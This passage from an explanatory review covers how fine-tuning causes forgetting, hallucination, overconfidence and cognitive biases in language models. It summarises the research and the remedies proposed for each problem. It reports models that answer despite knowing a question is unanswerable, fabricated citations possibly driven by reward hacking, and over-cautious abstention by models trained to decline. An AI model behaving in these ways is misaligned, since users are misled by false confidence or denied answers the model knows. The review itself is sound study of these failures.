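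### How a fact about Bergadena can change the answer about Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the network represents each subject $x$ by a vector $k_x$, its "key", and each possible answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$. It stores facts in a single matrix $W$, which is the sum of one term for each fact:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

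Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$, and $s_y(x)$ is the score of answer $y$ when someone asks about $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score, which for Milan is Italy.

Now train it on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One step of SFT adds a term of the same form to the matrix:

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\, k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. The step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena and lowers the scores of the answers the model would otherwise have produced.

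But the same matrix also answers questions about Milan. Multiplying the new term by Milan's key shows how much each of Milan's scores changes:

$$\text{change in } s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote inner products, which measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. The first factor is the size of the push towards Greece. The second is the overlap between the vectors for the two places, which determines how much of that push also affects Milan.

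As an invented example, suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, and each training step on Bergadena raises its score for Greece by 0.1 relative to Italy. If Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7, each step narrows Milan's gap by 0.07, and after 29 steps the model outputs Greece as Milan's country. With an overlap of 0.05, this would take 400 steps.

In the experiment the invented places were spread over many countries, so most of these pushes were in different directions and partly cancelled out. What remains behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. This leads to an approximate rule for the chance of forgetting an old fact $h$:

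$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j} \rho_{jh}^2$$

In this rule, $m_h$ is the old answer's lead over the nearest competing answer, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors, $\rho_{jh}$ is the overlap between new subject $j$ and the old subject, and $g$ is some decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore be more likely when there are more new facts, their subjects overlap more with the old one, the learning rate is higher, or the old answer's original lead is smaller. The effect of a smaller lead fits the heavier losses among "maybe known" facts.

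Kaplan and colleagues set out the simplifications behind this account. The derivation assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but their invented places shared a limited list of countries. It also assumes that each subject's key stays fixed during training, but the keys moved. While the model learned the task, the internal representation of the held-out places drifted by about 5% with both kinds of new place. The drift later reached about 11% with name-like places but stayed near 5% with identifiers.

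The rule also fails to match the results if the similarities in the table above are used directly as overlaps. A million random identifiers would have a total squared overlap of about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or roughly 200,000, compared with about 5,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The rule would predict far more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10. Raw similarity therefore can't be quite the overlap that matters. One likely reason is that part of the similarity is common to all subjects, and a push through that common part moves every old fact in the same way. When the new answers are spread evenly over many countries, such pushes should mostly cancel.

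### Lost facts and hidden facts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't cancel. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on biographies of fictitious people, then fine-tuned it only on new people. In one version, recall of some of the old facts collapsed early, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new facts, and then slowly declined again. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

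Their explanation uses a simple memory much like the one above, except that every key has an explicit shared part. Suppose half of the possible answers are northern towns and half are southern, and all of the new people come from the south. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to push every answer towards the south. That push goes through the shared part of the keys, so northerners the model learned earlier get southern answers too. The model still has the information that distinguishes one northerner from another, but the shift towards southern answers now outweighs it.

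The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal vectors to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger common shift makes the part that identifies each person smaller. Once the model has learned the individual new people, the shift starts to interfere with recalling them too, so training reduces it and the model can recall the old northerners again. Meanwhile, the small changes specific to each fact keep adding up and cause the lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization from their simple memory, the collapse was permanent. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back.

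A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that a fact is gone or that the model can't retrieve it. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) raises a third possibility, that the model gives the right answer in a form the scoring doesn't recognise. Gekhman and colleagues had checked for this in the base model by examining 100 answers that their exact-match scoring rejected. They found that 90 were wrong, and the other ten were paraphrases of the official answer or were more or less specific than it. Someone asking about Milan gets the same false answer whether the fact is hidden or erased. The difference matters more to a developer, because a hidden fact may come back without retraining the model on it.

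### Questions that look alike

Interference between place names doesn't obviously explain why new facts about locations would cause errors about founders. Damage can also spread between questions with similar wording. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They gave a base model extra pretraining on 2,000 of them, to be sure which facts it had learned, and then fine-tuned it on questions.

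When all the birth years in its fine-tuning data were unknown to it, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about familiar people's birth years, compared with 55% for a model fine-tuned only on known facts. The gap was smaller for other kinds of question. The model trained on unknown birth years scored 62% on death years and 18% on real questions from EntityQuestions, while the other model scored 65% and 20%.

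These comparisons are between two fine-tuned models, so they don't measure how far either one fell from its starting point. Some of the gap on birth years may come from the benefit of training on familiar birth years. The result also appeared in a larger model. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 74% lower, in relative terms, on the type of question whose training facts were all unknown, and about 10% lower on the real questions.

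Fine-tuning was especially harmful when every fact of one kind was unknown to the model. When the researchers made some of the birth years unknown and kept the rest, accuracy declined gradually at first. When they removed the remaining known birth years, leaving only a small number of unknown ones, the model did much worse. The overall share of unknown facts in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to the risk.

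Dang and colleagues rewrote the questions to test whether the loss of accuracy spreads through similar wording or similar meaning. One training task asked whether a person's birth year was an odd number. One variant used nearly the same words to ask whether it was even, while another kept the original meaning but used quite different words. Averaged over twelve such tasks, learning unknown facts reduced accuracy by 26% on the original questions, by 17% on those with similar words but a different meaning, and by 7% on those with the same meaning in different words. This leaves the errors about founders largely unexplained, because "Where is X located?" and "Who founded X?" have almost no words in common.

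The researchers link this to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens when producing the next one. After learning unknown facts, the models gave less weight to the person's name in the question and presumably relied more on the words around it. A test of this link had mixed results. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors, including on the real questions. But on those questions, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, so attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

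### Preventing the loss

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, before the model has learned many of the unknown facts. This worked well for Gekhman and colleagues, although they point out that a dataset with many tasks may have no single good stopping point. Stopping early also can't help much when all facts of one kind are unknown. In Dang's experiments, the relative accuracy gap on such questions was already about 52% after one epoch.

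Developers can also filter unknown facts out of the data. In the 2024 experiments, filtering removed most of the late decline in performance without lowering its peak. But keeping only the best-known facts worked less well. A model trained on "maybe known" facts scored 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained on highly known facts, because it became much better at recalling other "maybe known" facts.

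Another option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". A model trained this way was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 43.0% without the change, and its accuracy stayed the same however long training lasted. However, it answered only 59% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right. It gave fewer correct answers overall but made many fewer false statements.

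Researchers can freeze part of the network to teach a model a task without teaching it new facts. A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, and earlier research had suggested that the feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained only the attention layers of the small Qwen model. It learned the question format and almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of the old ones. In the larger models, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the several weight matrices inside each attention layer.

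If the model does need to learn the new facts, freezing is no use. For this case they used self-distillation. First they trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as a "teacher". Then they trained on the full data with an extra term in the loss. Leaving out a temperature setting, it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_\theta\big)$$

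The second term works like the KL penalty in RLHF, with the teacher as the reference model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. It uses the teacher's probabilities for the existing training text, so nobody has to generate or store the model's earlier answers.

The results for the small Qwen model were:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
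| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights alone. Many developers use it because it takes little compute, and it has a reputation for causing less forgetting. Here it helped by only about five points once the model had learned the new facts. Self-distillation kept the drop from the peak to about two points and only slightly reduced new learning.

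In the memory model, a penalty on probabilities may work better than one on weights because the interference shows up in the answer scores, where the KL term acts. A weight penalty penalizes all changes of the same size equally, including those that don't interfere with Milan. When the researchers applied the KL term to just the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, forgetting was still only about 3 points. With 76 random tokens it was about 10, the same as with no penalty.

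Dang and colleagues found an easier partial remedy, which is to change the order of the training data. They trained a model on unknown facts first, then on a final batch of known facts that made up 20% of the total. This brought its accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known facts into the rest of the data helped less. The final batch improved accuracy even on kinds of fact it didn't include, so the model was doing more than relearning particular answers.

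### Real instruction data

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and answers of a few words. In instruction data, by contrast, a response may run to several paragraphs and mix familiar facts with unfamiliar ones, and much of it may be advice or code with no facts to learn.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers from models they had tuned on public instruction datasets. Four experts marked phrases that were false or did not help answer the question. About 72% of the marked phrases appeared in the tuning data. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

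A matching phrase could be a coincidence, so the experts read the training examples in which the phrases occurred. They judged that 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models came from a related example in the tuning data, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from models tuned with LoRA. These judgements are better evidence of what the mistakes look like than of what caused them, and some of the marked phrases were true but irrelevant. Still, the pattern resembles interference, because the models borrowed from examples about similar concepts.

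The large difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA seems to conflict with the modest benefit in the table above. The two studies measured different things, but a likely reason for the discrepancy is that their LoRA models learned different amounts. Kaplan's experiment trained the LoRA model until it had learned 95% of the new facts. Ghosh and colleagues trained for three epochs, and their LoRA models mostly learned how to begin a response. After the opening, the models continued much as the base model would have.

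They also describe a kind of fabrication that short-answer tests can't detect. LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, has long and detailed responses. Models fully fine-tuned on it copied the length, and when they knew too little for a long answer, they often began correctly and then made things up. When the researchers had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses and tuned a model on the result, its answers had less depth but were more factual and more helpful. This fabrication comes from the style of the data, so removing unfamiliar facts wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

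Long responses are harder to filter because one answer may contain a dozen claims when the model has learned only eight of them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) classifies each claim in a response as known or unknown to the base model and changes the training text accordingly. On real instruction data, this reduced measured hallucinations and preserved the model's general abilities.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried their remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. They tested the small Qwen model on 229 questions about facts it could recall reliably before tuning. To measure how well it followed instructions, they had another language model compare its responses with reference answers on 200 prompts from the AlpacaEval test.

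| Training method | AlpacaEval preference rate | Final accuracy on known facts | Change from the best score in any run | Change from the run's own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

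The headline loss of 7.4 points is measured from a peak of 86.9%, which the standard run reached after its third epoch. From the start of that run, the loss is 2.6 points, or about six questions out of 229, too few to say with confidence that ordinary tuning left the model worse than the base model. The later decline is better supported, since accuracy on the known facts fell by 6.6 points, to 80.3%, between the third epoch and the fourth. Stopping after the third would have given a model that recalled more of these facts than it did before tuning, but the researchers chose the fourth as the best stopping point because instruction following was best there.

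## Why do tuned models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Tuned models guess largely because developers' grading can reward a guess but usually doesn't reward "I don't know". New facts in the tuning data can't fully explain the guessing, since models also invent answers about things that no stage of training covered. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these inventions to the statistics of pretraining and to the way developers grade models afterwards. The argument explains well why fabrication persists. Whether tuning makes a model less willing to admit ignorance is a separate question, and the answer differs between stages of training.

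### Why a base model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues first argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Suppose the text includes 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people it mentions only once. The share of items that appear only once in a sample estimates how often the next item will be new, a rule that goes back to Alan Turing. About a fifth of further birthday statements would therefore concern people who don't appear in the training text. A base model learns to write birthday statements about as often as they appear in its training text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, and a random date is right once in 365 times. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear once. Facts that the text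 repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday, cause few errors.

Their more general result connects writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier: if it gives a statement a probability above some threshold, count that as a verdict of "valid". The two error rates are related as follows:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

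Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is its error rate when classifying an even mix of true statements and random false ones. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the total probability the model and the training text give to the statements above the threshold. Suppose a model misclassifies 15% of birthday statements and has a $\delta$ of 0.01. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the model's error rate is at least 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 28%.

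Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. But a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The bound allows this because such a model no longer resembles its training text, so its $\delta$ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

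### What a guess is worth

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in this way, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Under this scoring, guessing is better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

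They propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score of answering is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average.

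| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a mistake | Average score, 30% sure | Average score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

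That version also includes an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions. The researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they still answered far too often. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

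The researchers then tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The remedy improved every model's score under the stated penalties.

The argument is weakest in its step from benchmarks to training. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models. They argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, which is plausible, but developers don't have to follow the scores. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while the later GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made far fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

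Benchmark scoring also helps explain why models keep guessing after tuning, but it explains less well why they would become worse at abstaining. Base models already guess, and tests that reward guessing give developers little reason to stop it. A model becomes worse at abstaining only if something in its training pushes it that way.

### When the training reward works like the benchmark

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses the benchmark's scoring rule as the training signal. A correct final answer earns 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested the effect of this scoring on how often models abstain.

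Researchers used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to rewrite competition maths problems so that nobody could solve them. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The rewrite removed the condition that the numbers start from 1, which left many possible answers. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the rewritten problems and judged about 87% of them to be properly unanswerable.

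Shi and colleagues trained four small models on maths problems, telling them in every question to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Before this training, the models declined at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the refusal rate, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

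The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. In the table, the first number in each cell is for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second is for training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, factual questions (SelfAware) | Declined, rewritten competition problems | Accuracy, solvable problems (GSM8K) |
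|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the models recovered far more than they had lost. The smallest barely changed on maths and needed a 30% share of unanswerable problems before its average refusal rate reached about 90%. Since the model and the training method stayed the same in each comparison, this is good evidence that rewarding models for abstaining makes them abstain. Together with the fall under ordinary training, this strongly suggests the reward was responsible, at least for small models and for questions with missing information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses the same problems to train a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and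 then say what information is missing.

### Which stages make abstention worse?

Earlier stages of tuning seem to help models avoid guessing. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg when the dog's weight is not given. They compared the saved versions of Tülu 3 from each stage of its post-training with the Llama 3.1 base model it started from.

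Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question. But on questions like the one about the dog, where the context lacks a needed detail, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the tuning data contained few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then lowered abstention. One would expect this pattern if the scoring rule caused the guessing, but the evidence comes from one family of models. Some of the early gain may also reflect the base model's difficulty in behaving like an assistant at all.

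The study's best-known figure, a 24% average fall in abstention after "reasoning fine-tuning", is weaker evidence about rewards. It comes from two pairs of models, and in both pairs the developers trained the reasoning model to imitate reasoning written by another model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites the figure to support the view that reinforcement learning on outcomes selects against declining to answer. That view may be right, but reinforcement learning could only have affected these two models' abstention indirectly, through the reasoning they imitated.

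Reasoning models often seem to notice that a question can't be answered, and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the written reasoning than in the final answers, and giving one of the models more room to reason improved its accuracy but not its abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models have an internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a two-sentence reminder that the model may abstain markedly changes its behaviour. Because the reminder contains no facts or hints about the task, it would be little help if the model couldn't recognise an unanswerable question. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models keep reasoning after they have identified what is missing.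 Rewarding them for checking efficiently whether the task contains everything it needs improved abstention in four model families.

These results mostly concern prompts that leave out needed information, which a model can notice by reading carefully. A question about a stranger's birthday is different, because nothing in it shows whether the model knows the answer. Fake citations are closer to the birthday case. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the base models. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

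Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction that if training had taught models to fake support, fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fake it was strongest. It didn't, even after he added three more models for statistical power. Post-trained models may fabricate more citations simply because they supply citations when users ask, even when they have none to give. His verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven", and he says proof would require changing the reward during training. Shi and colleagues did change the reward, but for maths problems rather than citations.

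### Confidence before and after tuning

A model that guesses does less harm if it shows how unsure it is. That requires its confidence to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but reinforcement learning made the match worse.

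Recent open models show the same change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The study measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

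| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned, plain prompt | Calibration error, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
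| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average, of which the chat format accounted for only 2.7. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or percentages did not remove the difference. The percentage they gave was also 18 points higher on average when the conversation presented an answer as their own than when the same answer came from the user. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence rating is therefore a simple partial remedy.

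Calibration on open questions is harder to define, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had each model answer a question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. Many tuned models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

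The researchers attribute the difference to the training loss. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is instead trained on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, keeping the 60–40 split earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to give the likelier answer every time, so it looks certain but is right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty would slow this shift.

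Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so on this account it should harm calibration less. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was much better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports higher calibration error after supervised fine-tuning alone. The two results may be compatible, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and general instruction data doesn't much resemble multiple-choice exam questions.

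Lost calibration and fabrication are separate problems. A well-calibrated base model still makes up birthdays, but it gives a different one each time, so someone who asks repeatedly can see that it is guessing. According to the *Nature* paper, aligned models should be "poorly calibrated" in its narrow statistical sense, because a model that does not invent birthdays no longer matches its training text. Users need the model's words to reflect its chance of being right.

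Little is known about how well calibrated the leading commercial models are. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

### Too much caution

A model can also decline or hedge when it knows the answer, as InstructGPT did when asked about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as a calibration failure too, because a model that hedges on every response gives the user no useful signal. The right amount of caution depends on the penalty for a mistake. In the scoring table above, a model that is 80% sure should answer if a mistake loses 3 points and abstain if it loses 9.

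Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models they tested rarely abstained when they should have answered. The risk of abstaining too often is greater in models trained specifically to abstain. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) says these models can end up either too cautious or still too ready to make things up. In the maths experiments, mixing in 10% unanswerable problems lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points on AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems. When the share was 50%, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

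The loss of accuracy on factual questions could be larger than these figures suggest, because Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematical and scientific problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, but a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to every factual question would have declined all of them.

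## Does tuning create bias or bring out bias already learned?

Tuning seems to do both, and the balance depends on the kind of bias. Tuned models make several human-like errors of judgement that their base models barely show, but which errors appear depends more on the base model than on the tuning data. Researchers disagree more about sycophancy, with some finding that base models almost never follow a misleading hint and others that they readily do. On social bias, one comparison found that tuning hardly changed how models ranked groups of people internally but created a new difference in how they wrote for richer and poorer users.

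### Biases that appear after tuning

Some evidence against tuning comes from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which compared the cognitive biases of base models from three families with those of their tuned versions.

One test measures the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, both probabilities are four times as high, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number shouldn't change which option is better, so anyone who picks the $4,000 option in the first version should pick it in the second. Many people switch to the certain $3,000 instead. The bias score is how often the model picks the $3,000 option in the treatment version minus how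 often it does in the control version. A model that picks it 90% of the time in the treatment version and 70% in the control version scores 0.20.

They also tested belief bias and the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third product makes one of the original two more attractive. The decoy can favour either the cheaper or the more expensive product.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy, cheaper product | Decoy, expensive product |
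|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

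The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger in every tuned model, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results are more mixed. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could only lower its score. The T5 and Mistral comparisons isolate the effect of tuning better than the GPT-3 comparison, because OpenAI may have made other changes between GPT-3 and its successors.

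A base model's bias score near zero could mean that the model reasons consistently or that it isn't responding to the question at all. On the decoy questions, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The GPT models showed more belief bias as they became more accurate, perhaps because a model has to be able to judge arguments before a believable conclusion can mislead it.

One of the study's checks suggests that a base model can have a bias that the standard test misses. Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated example questions before each item to show the models the format. Base Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. So for this one bias in Mistral, tuning may have done little more than a few examples could.

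### Swapping the instruction data

Two years later, the same lead author, Itzhak, and colleagues studied where these biases come from. They had noticed that tuning moved some biases in opposite directions in different models. Belief bias on valid arguments and the certainty effect both rose in T5 and fell in OLMo, where the certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13. Belief bias on invalid arguments rose in both models. T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, a collection of language tasks, and OLMo's had used Tulu-2, which consists mostly of conversations.

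To find out whether the base models or the data were responsible, the researchers tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, then measured 32 biases in the twelve resulting models. If the data caused the difference, OLMo trained on T5's data should have behaved like T5, but on belief bias it didn't. The table gives the scores for all three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 (its own data) | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Flan (its own data) | T5 on Tulu-2 |
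|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |
| Certainty effect | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 |
| Framing effect | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 |
| In-group bias | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 |
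| Status-quo bias | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 |

Every OLMo run had a negative score on belief bias and every T5 run had a positive one, whichever data the researchers used. The framing effect also varied with the base model. This effect is a change of judgement when the same facts are reworded, such as a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". The pattern is much weaker for the certainty effect.

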